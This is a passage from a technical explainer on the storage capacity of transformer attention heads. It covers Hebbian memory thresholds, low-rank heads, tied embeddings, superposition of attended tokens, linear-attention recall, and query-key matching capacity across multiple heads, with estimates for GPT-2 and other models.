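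The constant 2 follows from the noise calculation. The largest of N Gaussian rivals is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above zero, and each standard deviation is √N/d. The best rival catches up with the correct token when

√(2 ln N) × √N / d = 1, or d² = 2N ln N.

This describes a typical token, but the Hebbian rule fails well before that point because the correct scores are noisy too. Barnfield and colleagues estimated how often a given wrong token outscores the correct one. The difference between the two scores averages 1 and has variance 2N/d², so it is negative with probability of about e^(−d²/4N). There are about N² such comparisons, so the expected number of failures is about N² e^(−d²/4N), which goes to zero only if d² exceeds 8N ln N. That corresponds to a load of 1/8, a quarter of the best possible. Giorlandino and colleagues found the same limit with an approximate calculation,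 and it agreed with their simulations.

Barnfield and colleagues closed the gap by adding corrections for the tokens that a Hebbian matrix handles poorly. Their construction reserves a small share of the dimensions and builds a Hebbian matrix in the rest. It then finds the tokens whose correct output scores below a wrong one, or too little above it, and uses the reserved dimensions to add extra outer products for only those tokens. Few tokens need correction, so the extra terms add little noise. To prove that no matrix does better, they treated each comparison between a correct and a wrong token as an inequality that W must satisfy. Beyond the threshold, they could multiply some of these inequalities by positive numbers and add them to get 0 > 0, so no matrix can satisfy them all.

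Trained matrices reach a similar result without an explicit repair step. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices with d = 150 and plotted the scores. The wrong tokens' scores kept a Gaussian distribution, while the correct scores moved to just above the typical largest wrong score. Below the threshold, the correct scores also varied much less than the wrong ones. Under the Hebbian rule, the correct scores vary as much as the wrong ones, so their average must be high for even the lowest to exceed the wrong scores.

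A memory near its limit therefore retrieves tokens by narrow margins, and it needs large weights to turn those margins into high probabilities. Barnfield and colleagues used this effect to locate the limit in simulations. As they added pairs, the size of the trained weights rose to a pronounced peak, which they took as the point where perfect retrieval ends.

### The threshold for a narrow head

An attention head's OV matrix is far from full rank. Giorlandino and colleagues derived the threshold for a matrix whose rank is a fraction κ of d, where κ = d_head / d_model for a head:

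critical load = ½ × ∫ (1/π) √(4 − s²) s² ds, from s_κ to 2.

Here s is a singular value, which measures how strongly a matrix passes on one of its d independent directions. After rescaling, the singular values of a large Hebbian matrix follow the density (1/π)√(4 − s²) between 0 and 2, and s_κ is the value that a fraction κ of them exceed. The best narrow head keeps the strongest directions and drops the rest. The integral is the kept directions' share of the total squared strength.

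If that share is E, dropping the other directions lowers the correct score from 1 to E. It also multiplies the variance of the noise by E, so the typical size of the noise falls only to √E times its earlier value. The ratio of the correct score to the noise is therefore multiplied by √E. Since the noise grows with √N, the critical load is multiplied by E, falling from 1/2 to E/2.

The integral has a simple solution. Find the angle ψ, in radians, for which ψ − sin ψ = πκ. Then

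critical load = (2ψ − sin 2ψ) / (4π).

At full rank, κ = 1 and ψ = π, which gives 1/2 again. For GPT-2 small, κ = 64/768 = 1/12 and ψ = 1.190, which gives a critical load of 0.135. With a twelfth of the rank, a head keeps 27 percent of the full-rank load, because the strongest directions contribute much more than the average direction. Sixty-four directions chosen at random would keep only about 8 percent. The load of 0.135 is slightly above the 0.125 that the Hebbian rule reaches with all 768 dimensions.

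The proof for narrow matrices is incomplete. In the original problem, all inputs share the same output vectors, so the inequalities for different tokens depend on one another. Giorlandino and colleagues therefore studied a decoupled problem, where each input has its own independent set of competing output vectors. They proved that the formula gives the exact threshold for the decoupled problem at every κ. They also proved that, below this threshold, a matrix of the given rank can store all the pairs in the original problem. Nobody has proved that storage is impossible above the threshold, except at loads over 1/2, where even a full-rank matrix fails.

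The missing step is hard because the full-rank proof cannot account for rank. The proof combines linear inequalities, so if it rules out a set of matrices, it also rules out all their averages, which can have full rank even when the matrices themselves have low rank. Numerical evidence still supports the formula. For κ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, trained matrices failed at indistinguishable loads in the original and decoupled problems.

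### What the formula implies for real head sizes

Neither group applied the formula to a language model, so the following figures are an extrapolation. For one head of GPT-2 small,

N ln N = 0.1346 × 768² ≈ 79,400, so N ≈ 8,700.

In the large-size limit, the theorem guarantees that a single head can store about 8,700 pairs, or about one for every 11 of its value and output weights. A full-rank matrix of the same width could store about 28,700 pairs, the value of N at which N ln N = 294,912. For a single head, only numbers above 28,700 have been proved impossible. Both 8,700 and 28,700 are below the vocabulary size of 50,257.

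| Model | d_model | d_head | Critical load | Pairs per head | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 64 | 0.135 | 8,700 | 50,257 |
| gpt-oss-120b and 20b | 2,880 | 64 | 0.041 | 32,600 | 201,088 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4,096 | 128 | 0.056 | 83,000 | 100,278 |

The number of pairs a head can store depends as much on the width of the residual stream as on the head dimension. When κ is small, the kept directions all have singular values close to 2, and the critical value of N ln N approaches 2 × d_head × d_model. The gpt-oss models have the same head dimension as GPT-2 small, but each head could store almost four times as many pairs because the residual stream is almost four times as wide. In Olmo 3 7B, one head could store pairs for almost the whole vocabulary, and a head dimension of about 160 instead of 128 would be enough for all of it.

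These numbers are probably too low for matrices of realistic size. The formula is exact only in the limit of infinite size, and both groups found that trained matrices stored more than it predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that a better approximation at full rank is

d² = N(2 ln N − 3 ln ln N).

Their simulations gave a coefficient of −2.97 rather than −3. For a width of 768, the corrected formula gives about 41,600 pairs instead of 28,700. No such correction exists for narrow matrices. If a similar one raised the limit for a GPT-2 head by half, the head could store about 13,000 pairs, still only about a quarter of the vocabulary.

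The assumption of random vectors is harder to assess. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that stretching all the embeddings along certain directions leaves the threshold unchanged, because W can undo the stretching without changing its rank. But this argument covers only vectors that remain Gaussian. Trained embeddings also form groups of similar tokens, and tokens in the same group are harder to tell apart than random ones. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (Bocchi, Negri and colleagues, 2026) studies a related linear model that learns to predict tokens from examples. Its approximate calculation shows that the best possible learner first resolves the directions in which the vocabulary varies most. The paper is about how much data a model needs rather than how many pairs it can store, but the result suggests that a trained matrix would not serve all tokens equally well.

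The threshold is also strict, because it requires every token to win on the head's output alone. A model could leave rare tokens unstored, but they would still compete with the stored ones, so each stored token would have to beat all 50,256 others. By the same noise argument, this lowers the figure for one GPT-2 head from 8,700 to about 7,300. Because some tokens are far more common than others, a head that stored the 7,300 most common could still copy much of an ordinary text.

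A matrix can store even more pairs if the correct token doesn't have to rank first. Barnfield and colleagues also analysed a weaker standard, in which the correct token only has to beat the average of its k strongest rivals, which guarantees it a place in the top k. For a fixed ratio of k to N, the ln N disappears from the threshold, and the number of pairs can grow in proportion to d². For GPT-2's width and vocabulary, their formula gives a k of about 70. A full-rank matrix that cannot rank all 50,257 tokens first could therefore rank nearly all of them in its top 70, and other parts of the model could make the final choice. They derived this result only for full-rank matrices, so it does not show what k would be for a single head.

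### When one projection copies every token

The limit is very different if each token's input and output vectors are the same. W can then be the identity matrix, which contains no information about individual tokens. A head's rank is too low for the identity, but in GPT-2 the head can project every vector onto 64 of the 768 dimensions and write the result back. Tokens are then scored by comparing short random vectors, and nearly every token is copied correctly once d_head is well above 2 ln V, which is about 22 for GPT-2.

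With tied vectors, all tokens share the same 64 directions, so a new token needs no weights of its own, but it adds one more token that competes with the others. Doubling the vocabulary raises 2 ln V by only 1.4 dimensions. With unrelated vectors, each new token needs its own share of the weights, and doubling the vocabulary requires slightly more than twice as many weights.

GPT-2 ties its embeddings, so the figure of 8,700 does not limit how many tokens its heads can copy. It would apply to a GPT-2 head that had to store arbitrary pairs, such as one that mapped each token to an unrelated partner. Tying does not help store these pairs, because no single projection turns every token into its partner.

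The two vectors do not have to be identical for this shortcut to work. If one fixed rotation turned every embedding into the corresponding unembedding, the head's output matrix could include that rotation, and copying would be as cheap as with tied vectors. A partial match also helps. Suppose that, after the best rotation, a token's two vectors have a cosine of c, and the rest of the output vector is random. If the head keeps d_head dimensions, the correct token scores about c√d_head times the typical wrong score. The best rival scores about √(2 ln V) times the typical wrong score, so a typical token wins if

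d_head > 2 ln V / c².

Setting c = 1 gives the tied case again. With c = 0.5, the required dimension is four times as large, or 87 for GPT-2's vocabulary.

### Where trained embeddings fall

According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 tie their embeddings, while DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 do not. Many small and medium-sized models tie them as standard, but several of the largest no longer do.

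In untied models, a direct comparison suggests that the two sets of vectors are unrelated. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's embedding with its unembedding in several such models and found them largely perpendicular. But this comparison cannot detect a rotation. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) looked for one in OLMo and Pythia models by fitting a map from the input vectors to the output vectors:

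| Map from embedding to unembedding | Mean cosine, OLMo | Mean cosine, Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Best rotation | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Best linear map | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The paper describes this similarity as limited, and it is for replacing one set of vectors with the other, but it could help a great deal with copying. With these cosines, the formula above implies that a typical token in a vocabulary of GPT-2's size would need between about 66 and 112 dimensions. A head with 128 dimensions could then copy most tokens through the shared map alone, while a head with 64 would have too few dimensions for many of them and would have to store some of the translation pair by pair.

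This estimate is probably optimistic. A fitted matrix can align even unrelated vectors to some extent, because it has d² adjustable entries. With random vectors for 50,000 tokens and a width of 2,048, the best linear map would reach a cosine of about 0.2. The measured alignment may also come partly from components that many tokens share, such as a direction that separates common tokens from rare ones. These components raise the cosine between a token's two vectors, but they don't help distinguish the token from others that share them.

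In tied models, the shared vectors are more like an untied model's output vectors than its input vectors. In the same paper, linear maps trained from each matrix of an untied OLMo model to the matrix of a tied one gave a mean cosine of 0.72 from the output matrix and 0.53 from the input matrix. A first-layer head in a tied model therefore reads vectors whose geometry suits scoring tokens, which is convenient for copying.

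A head in an untied model may not have to do the translation itself either. *Representational Capacity* describes the change from the input space to the output space as gradual along the residual stream. A projection is enough if earlier layers have already moved a token's vector towards its unembedding by the time a copying head reads it, or if the head writes in an intermediate form that later layers translate. In both cases the model stores the translation once, in layers that all its heads share, and the limit of N ln N ≈ 2 × d_head × d_model no longer applies to each head separately. The limit most constrains a head that reads raw, untied embeddings and writes straight to the logits, as in a one-layer transformer without feed-forward layers.

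## What happens when a head attends to several tokens at once?

When a head splits its attention, it writes a weighted average of several value vectors, so the same d_head numbers have to encode all the tokens' identities. As a result, the highest-scoring token can be one the head never attended to. In the toy head with eight tokens around a circle, suppose the head attends equally to two tokens 90 degrees apart. The average of their codes points at a third token, halfway between them. That token scores 0.71, while the two attended tokens score 0.5 each.

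### How many identities fit in one average

Such mistakes become rarer with more dimensions. Suppose a head attends equally to k different tokens, whose codes are random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. The average is the sum of the k codes divided by k. The division shrinks every score equally and so leaves the ranking alone, which means we can work with the sum. An attended token scores

1 + the sum of its overlaps with the other k − 1 attended tokens,

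and any other token scores the sum of its overlaps with all k. Each overlap has a typical size of 1/√d and a random sign, so k of them add up to about √(k/d). The highest of roughly V such scores is about √(2 ln V) times larger. A typical attended token therefore outscores every unattended token if

√(2k ln V / d) < 1, or d > 2k ln V.

Each additional token requires another 2 ln V dimensions. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, 2 ln V is 21.6, so a head dimension of 64 is enough for about three tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 and a head dimension of 128, which is enough for about five.

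This estimate is slightly pessimistic for codes of equal length. The sum of k codes has a length of about √k, and the best-placed unattended token in GPT-2's vocabulary has a cosine of about 0.5 with it, so that token scores about 0.5√k. This reaches 1 at k = 4 instead of 3. The decline around that point is gradual:

| Tokens attended equally (d = 64, V = 50,257) | Approximate chance that a given one outscores all unattended tokens |
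|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 29% |

With three tokens, all three outscore the rest only about 60 percent of the time.

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, worked out the accuracy of this kind of readout for sums of many random codes. For a small error rate ε, their result amounts to

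d = 4k [ln(V − 1) − ln 2ε].

With GPT-2's vocabulary and a 1 percent error rate, the formula gives 59 dimensions per token. It is too strict for sums of two or three codes, as the table shows, but it explains why reliable retrieval of many tokens takes more than twice the dimensions of the typical threshold. They also found that such a sum can deliver about half a bit per dimension. At that rate, 64 dimensions carry 32 bits, or about two GPT-2 tokens of 15.6 bits each. When they trained the codes and the readout by gradient descent on random sequences, the result was no better than with random codes.

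Their sums preserved order because a fixed scrambling of the codes marked each position in the sequence. A head's average doesn't mark position, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give the same average under equal attention unless the value vectors themselves contain information about position.

The threshold describes typical sets of tokens, and a guarantee requires more dimensions. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved that d ≥ 2k ln(2V/δ)/ε² is enough to keep every score within ε of its ideal value, with probability 1 − δ, for any set of k tokens chosen independently of the codes. With ε set to one half, which separates attended from unattended tokens, and a 1 percent chance of failure, GPT-2's vocabulary requires 129 dimensions per attended token, six times as many as in the typical case.

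The earlier requirement of about k² ln V dimensions applies when a readout must work for every possible set of k tokens. In some sets, the overlaps can all have the same sign and add up to k times their typical size instead of √k times, so a head that handles most sets well can still fail on these. Garg and colleagues therefore kept each overlap below ε/k in their construction.

### Why a decoder does better

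The head's output can still identify the tokens when the ranking is wrong. GPT-2's vocabulary contains about 2 × 10¹³ sets of three tokens, so specifying one takes 44 bits, far fewer than 64 numbers can hold. Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list with few nonzero entries from a small number of weighted sums, called measurements. Here the list has one entry per token, and each of the head's d numbers is a measurement. Garg and colleagues contrast their own result with a classical one, which shows that on the order of k log(V/k) measurements are enough to recover every list with k nonzero entries exactly. Among all lists that would produce the same measurements, the decoder picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

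A linear readout does worse than a decoder that identifies the tokens one at a time, because it scores each token separately and the other attended tokens act as noise. Once the decoder has identified a token, it can subtract that token's code from the sum of k codes. The remaining k − 1 codes interfere less, and the interference keeps falling until none is left for the last token.

For typical sets, this advantage mostly affects the constant factor. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (2008) analysed an estimator that keeps the k items with the largest dot products. *An Estimation Theoretic Approach for Sparsity Pattern Recovery in the Noisy Setting* (2009) notes that, at a fixed noise level, the number of measurements this estimator needs grows at the same rate as for the lasso, a standard nonlinear decoder.

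The constant can still matter. In *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023) compared ten decoders on sums of random 500-dimensional codes. For an alphabet of 100 symbols, the best decoders combined the lasso with step-by-step subtraction and recovered 1.26 bits per dimension, about twice the previous record of 0.60, but they needed several orders of magnitude more operations than the plain dot-product readout. When too many of the initial guesses were wrong, subtracting them added noise.

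A head's direct path to the logits is a single matrix multiplication, so it can't decode the average of several tokens step by step. Garg and colleagues showed that adding a constant and a nonlinear activation function to each token's readout barely helps. Linearity also limits later matrices that read the average. Bietti and colleagues point out that a linear memory given the sum of two tokens returns the sum of their separate outputs, so it can't assign the pair an output of its own. Later layers are nonlinear and could decode in several steps. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can decode this way, but calls the connection to real language models speculative.

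### Selecting before copying

Softmax attention can avoid most of the interference because it selects positions before it mixes their values. Attention weights depend on the lead in score in the same way as token probabilities do. In GPT-2's full context of 1,024 positions, a position whose score is 6.9 higher than every other gets at least half of the attention, and one with a lead of 11.5 gets 99 percent. The mixed value then comes almost entirely from one token, however many other tokens the text contains.

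The correct token can rank first with much less attention than this. When the weights are unequal, the number k in the threshold becomes

k = (sum of all squared weights) / (squared weight of the token to be copied).

Suppose a head gives some of its attention to the token to be copied and spreads the rest evenly over 1,023 different tokens. The random codes of those other tokens largely cancel out, so in a GPT-2 head the token to be copied would need only about 2 percent of the attention to outscore them. Real text is less favourable because tokens repeat. If 5 percent of the positions hold the word " the", evenly spread attention gives " the" a total weight of about 5 percent, and it outscores a token with 2 percent. Diffuse attention therefore favours tokens that are frequent in the text.

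Diffuse attention lowers the probability of copied tokens much more than their rank. In a GPT-2 head with random codes, a fully attended token needs a logit of 11.9 to reach a probability of one half. Suppose the head's outputs are just large enough to produce that logit. If the token receives only half of the attention and the rest is spread thinly, its logit falls to about 6 and its probability to about 0.6 percent. If the head instead divides its attention equally among three tokens, their combined probability is below 0.3 percent, though they would usually still rank near the top. Larger value vectors or other heads could make up the difference, but sharper attention achieves the same without either.

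### Averaging a chosen set of positions

Some tasks require a head to combine several positions. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) studies one called sparse averaging. Each of N positions holds a data vector and a list of q positions, and the output at each position must be the average of the data vectors at the positions on its list. A head can do this by giving each listed position a weight of about 1/q.

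"Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers" proves that a single head can average the data vectors of any q chosen tokens out of N, to any desired accuracy, if its dimension is at least on the order of d′ + q log N, where d′ is the length of the data vectors. This assumes arbitrary computation at each position before the attention step and enough bits per number, although the required number of bits grows very slowly. With unlimited precision, a dimension on the order of d′ + q is enough. The paper also proves that a one-layer, one-head transformer can't get within 1/(2q) of the correct average if its dimension times the number of bits per number is below a constant times q, even with arbitrary computation at each position before and after attention.

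The lower bound applies to the size of the query, not the value vector. In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, each hold a string of q bits and want to know whether both strings have a one in the same place. Alice encodes her string in a list of positions, and Bob encodes his in the data vectors. The average would give them the answer. Finding that answer is known to require q bits of communication in the worst case, and Alice sends Bob only her query, so the query must contain at least about q bits.

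The result therefore limits how many arbitrary positions a head can pick out, not how many identities its output can hold. A head that attends to every position matching some simple pattern doesn't have to specify each one. The task also only requires computing the average. Reading the individual tokens back out is a separate problem, where the condition d > 2k ln V applies again.

### Linear attention must store everything first

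Linear attention, a cheaper alternative to softmax attention, can't select before mixing. It removes the softmax, so a position's weight is simply the dot product of the query q with that position's key. The output is then

sum over positions i of (q · k_i) v_i,

and the model can compute it from one matrix, the sum of the outer products of all values and keys so far. This matrix, called the state, keeps the same size however long the text becomes. A softmax head instead keeps a separate key and value for every position, so its memory grows with the text.

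The state is a Hebbian memory like the one in the previous section, except that its pairs come from the text rather than the weights. When a state of S numbers stores N pairs, the interference is typically about √(N/S), and the limit for retrieving a typical pair is N = S/(2 ln V). For one head with GPT-2's dimensions, S would be 64 × 64 = 4,096 and the limit would be about 190 pairs.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, derived the same threshold for a simplified form of Mamba, a language model architecture that also has a fixed-size state. When N is large, their formula for the chance of recalling a given pair is approximately

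Φ(√(S/N) − √(2 ln V)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw is below x. The chance is one half at the threshold and changes gradually on either side. They also proved that any recurrent model with a fixed-size state needs memory at least proportional to N log V for reliable recall, so a cleverer update rule can improve only the constant.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured this capacity in trained models. Their task presents random key-value pairs, then repeats the keys, and the model has to produce the matching values. The number of correct answers was close to S/32 with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values, and close to S/36 with 32,768 tokens. Accuracy declined smoothly as they added pairs. Changing the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million made little difference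 when S stayed the same. Softmax attention solved every setting in the main comparison.

These numbers fit the theory well. Multiplying Koren and colleagues' formula by N gives the expected number of correct answers, which peaks at about S/32 for 8,192 tokens and S/36 for 32,768. The match is this close partly by luck, since their correction for tasks with many queries would lower both peaks by about a fifth. The small drop between the two vocabularies is stronger evidence for the theory, because it depends only on the logarithm of V.

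Measured capacity can also reflect how well training went. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) found in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* that recurrent models learned recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that earlier comparisons had sometimes missed that range. Softmax attention was far less sensitive to the learning rate, but it needed two layers, which is consistent with the induction circuit. A single attention layer failed until they added a convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens.

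Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted that a state the size of one layer's in their language models could hold about 3,600 pairs. Given 4,096 pairs, plain linear attention recalled 3,018, and DeltaNet, a variant that partly overwrites old entries when it stores new ones, recalled 3,442. Ordinary language-model training did not make full use of this capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto asked pretrained models of about 340 million parameters to repeat a passage of 2,048 tokens, and gave them the correct preceding tokens at each step. The softmax model predicted 95.4 percent of the tokens correctly, and DeltaNet predicted 56 percent. After fine-tuning on copying, DeltaNet reached 99.8 percent on passages twice as long, with the same state size.

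## How does a head match tokens with short queries and keys?

Softmax attention can select a single position only if that position's score is well above the others. An induction head must select the position whose preceding token equals the current token, and it must detect that match from a query and a key of d_head numbers each.

### One code for both occurrences

Call the current token A and its embedding e_A, so the query is W_Q e_A. At the position after an earlier token x, the previous-token head has written Φe_x into the residual stream, where Φ is that head's OV matrix. If we ignore everything else in the residual stream, the match score is

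(W_Q e_A) · (W_K Φ e_x) / √d_head,

and the induction head needs this score to be highest when x = A.

Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, restate a set of weights by Bietti and colleagues that achieves this. The query matrix is the identity, and the key matrix has one term for each token k that the head must match:

W_K = sum over k of e_k (Φ e_k)ᵀ.

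Φ is the same in every term of this sum, so the sum equals (sum of e_k e_kᵀ) Φᵀ. With random embeddings and many more tokens than dimensions, the bracketed sum is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. W_K is then nearly a multiple of Φᵀ and contains no information about individual tokens, so it doesn't quickly run out of capacity as the Hebbian list of token pairs it resembles would.

A narrow head can use the same shortcut by setting W_Q = W_K Φ. Both occurrences of A then pass through the same projection, and the match score is the dot product of two identical codes. As with copying through tied embeddings, a typical match scores highest if d_head exceeds 2 ln n, where n is the number of different tokens it is compared against. If all 1,024 positions of a GPT-2 text held different tokens, the head would need about 14 dimensions. To work in any text, it must separate A from the whole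 vocabulary, which takes about 22 dimensions, well below a head dimension of 64.

The matching position's score must also exceed the others by enough to attract most of the attention. With random 64-dimensional codes and 1,023 competing positions, the matching position gets half of the attention when its score, after division by √64, is about 7.4. This requires queries and keys with lengths of about 7.7. The score must be higher still if the head attends to the first token of the text when there is no match, as Elhage and colleagues observed. The first token then needs a fixed score high enough to outweigh all the non-matching positions together, and a true match has to beat that score.

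The key depends on what the previous-token head copies, so if that head spreads its attention, the key contains a mixture of tokens and less of A. Wang and Sato analysed a simplified two-layer model in which each trained matrix takes one gradient step. With absolute positional encodings, which give each position its own vector, the strength of the learned link between neighbouring positions was proportional to 1/t at position t. With relative encodings, which depend only on the distance between positions, the link was equally strong at every position.

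Masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of always writing from left to right, need a slightly different match because the current token is hidden. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports that the induction heads in these models compare neighbouring tokens instead. A previous-token head in the first layer supplies the main matching signal to both the query at the hidden position and the key at the source. Because the same head writes both signals, they are already in the same form.

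The weights of one GPT-2 head show that queries and keys of only 64 numbers can match tokens across nearly the whole vocabulary. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, counting both from zero. When earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, this head attends to that occurrence and, unlike an induction head, lowers the token's logit. *Copy Suppression* computes the match score between every predicted token, represented by its unembedding vector, and every source token, represented by the first feed-forward layer's output. In this test, 95.72 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary matched themselves better than any other token.

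This result could have been trivial, because GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings and the head might simply match similar vectors. McDougall and colleagues tested this by using the feed-forward outputs for both queries and keys, and the self-matches ranked much lower. So the head has learned to match a prediction with an input token. However, each input in this test represented a single token, and the researchers caution that the setup does not fully reproduce how the head works on text.

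### How far can keys shrink?

In *Thin Keys, Full Values*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with short queries and keys but full-length values. In one task, a four-layer model with four heads per layer saw eight random key-value pairs from a vocabulary of 16 tokens and had to return the value for a given key. Its best accuracy was 65.2 percent with one query-key dimension per head and 100 percent with two. This fits the geometry of codes, because in one dimension only the largest and smallest codes can score highest, while in two dimensions all 16 can if they are placed on a circle. One dimension per head was enough when the model only had to copy the token eight positions back, whatever that token was.

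Language modelling worsened gradually as the query-key dimension shrank. Yao and colleagues reduced this dimension from 64 per head in a 125-million-parameter model with a 22,000-token vocabulary and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Query-key dimensions per head | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 16 | 4.3% |
| 8 | 7.2% |
| 4 | 11.0% |

At 7 billion parameters, models with 32 and 128 query-key dimensions per head reached almost the same perplexity (9.2 and 9.3) after training on 20 billion tokens.

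Yao and colleagues suggest that attention mostly distinguishes a few hundred categories, such as grammatical roles, and so needs far fewer dimensions than one might expect from the vocabulary size. That may be true of most heads, but perplexity averages over all heads and tokens, so a model could lose much of its exact matching with little effect on the average. Yao and colleagues note that long-context retrieval may be more sensitive.

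### Arbitrary relations between tokens

Some heads must match a token with a different one, such as a country with its capital. The QK matrix then has to store each pair separately, as an OV matrix does when it maps tokens to unrelated partners. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) analyses how many such relations one attention layer can hold.

The task starts with a directed graph, a set of m items joined by m′ one-way links. The graph is fixed, and the layer's weights must encode it. The layer then receives a context, which is any selection of the items, and must find every link between two items in that context. Each head k computes a score for each ordered pair of items u and v,

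S_k(u, v) = (query of u in head k) · (key of v in head k),

and the layer reports a link if the highest score from any head exceeds a fixed threshold. Adler measures the cost by adding up the key lengths of all the heads. If each of h heads has keys of length d_k, this total key dimension is D_K = h × d_k. For a layer of GPT-2 small, it is 12 × 64 = 768.

Most of the analysis concerns permutation graphs, where each item has one outgoing and one incoming link. Each item therefore has only one target to attend to, which rules out multiple targets as an obvious reason several heads might help.

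### Random signatures

The construction is simplest with one-hot embeddings, which have one dimension per item. Each query and key is then a separate row of weights, so any choice of queries and keys is possible. Adler gives every item j a random signature w_j, a list of d_k entries, each +1 or −1. The key of j is w_j, and the query of i is the signature of i's target.

The score between i and its target is exactly d_k, because every entry agrees. For any other item, the score is a sum of d_k random signs, which typically has size √d_k. A threshold of d_k/2 separates the two cases. By a standard bound, the chance that a given wrong pair exceeds the threshold is at most e^(−d_k/8). There are about m² wrong pairs, and all of them are likely to stay below the threshold if d_k is somewhat above 16 ln m, or about 173 for a vocabulary of GPT-2's size. One head is therefore enough, and its dimension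 grows only with the logarithm of m. The same weights work in every context, because a context that leaves out some items only has fewer wrong pairs.

This method relies on an embedding as long as the vocabulary. With random embeddings of length d_model, much smaller than m, the head must first identify the item from its embedding. Adler's construction takes the dot product of the incoming embedding with every item's embedding. The result is 1 for the correct item and about 1/√d_model, with a random sign, for each of the others. The head then applies the same signatures, but the small nonzero products add some of the other items' signatures to both the query and the key.

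If a head serves B items, the leaked signatures in its query have a total squared weight of about B/d_model, and so do those in its key. Their dot product typically has size (B/d_model)√d_k. The worst case among all pairs is larger by a factor of about √(log m), so the correct score of d_k stands out only if

d_k > constant × (B/d_model)² log m.

A single head serves all m items, so B = m. With h heads that each serve an equal share of the items, B is m/h, and each head holds signatures only for its own share. The total key dimension is then proportional to (m/d_model)² log m / h, so doubling the number of heads halves the total. Adding heads stops reducing the total when B is about d_model, because each head still needs on the order of log m dimensions to distinguish its signatures.

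| Construction for a permutation graph | Heads | Total key dimension, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot embeddings | 1 | log m |
| Compressed embeddings, one head | 1 | (m/d_model)² log m |
| Compressed embeddings, split among heads | m/d_model | (m/d_model) log m |

The middle row applies only to this construction, and Adler does not claim that every single-head design needs as much. But when the embeddings are compressed enough, one head fails because its QK matrix has only d_model rows and columns, and making the keys longer than d_model does not help. For example, at a width of 32, the finite-size formula of Barnfield and colleagues gives a limit of about 190 arbitrary pairs, so one head could not get 256 links right in every context.

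### Bounds on the total key dimension

Adler proved that no arrangement of heads can do much better than the split construction. The query and key matrices together contain 2 × d_model × D_K weights. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, they can take only so many settings, and every possible graph with m′ links needs a different setting. Counting the graphs gives

D_K ≥ constant × (m′/d_model) log(m²/m′).

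The bound also holds for weights of unlimited precision if the weights and embeddings have bounded size and the scores clear the threshold by a fixed margin. It gives the requirement's growth rate but not its constant factor. For GPT-2's width and vocabulary, with one link per token and 16-bit weights, the counting argument alone requires only about 35 dimensions in total.

For general graphs, Adler splits the links into groups in which no two links share a source or a target, with at most d_model links per group. Each group gets its own head with on the order of log m dimensions. The total is at most on the order of

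(m′/d_model + Δ) log m,

where Δ is the largest number of links into or out of any item. The proof assumes random embeddings of length 1 and a width of at least a constant times log m. The upper and lower bounds match, up to a constant, if Δ is no larger than about m′/d_model and the graph is sparse, meaning that m′ grows more slowly than m² by some fixed power of m. For very dense graphs, or graphs where a few items have most of the links, a gap remains.

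### Experiments on matching capacity

To test the predictions, Adler trained the query and key matrices and the threshold while keeping random embeddings fixed. The graphs had 64 to 512 items, the widths ranged from 16 to 64, and the number of heads from 1 to 64. Each context held 16 items. Success meant an average F1 score of at least 0.99. F1 falls with both missed and false links.

Performance stayed low until the total key dimension reached a narrow range, then rose sharply. The smallest successful total closely followed the theory:

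D_K ≈ 1.19 × m log m / d_model.

Excluding three points where the width was too small for the theory's assumptions, the slope was 0.97 and the fit was even closer. The best number of heads rose roughly in proportion to m/d_model, and the keys in each head stayed short, with 5 to 24 dimensions and a median of 11. In denser graphs with 128 items, the required total followed the number of links.

Extrapolating the two slopes to GPT-2's width and vocabulary gives about 840 and 680 dimensions for matching each token to one arbitrary partner. Storing one such relation would therefore take roughly all 768 key dimensions of a GPT-2 layer, whereas a head can recognise identical tokens with about 22. These extrapolations are rough because GPT-2's vocabulary is about 100 times larger than the largest graph used for the fit. Under the fitted rule for the number of heads, storing the relation would also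 take about 100 heads, but a GPT-2 layer has 12.

### From the maximum to real attention

Taking the highest score across heads makes the proofs easier, but a real model adds the outputs of all its heads. Because of the softmax, a head with no relevant link still attends somewhere and may add an unwanted token to the output. In the simplified model, that head does no harm as long as its scores stay below the threshold. The simplification also leaves out values and later layers. Adler chose the maximum because some nonlinearity is essential. If the layer added the heads' scores, several heads would be equivalent to one large head.

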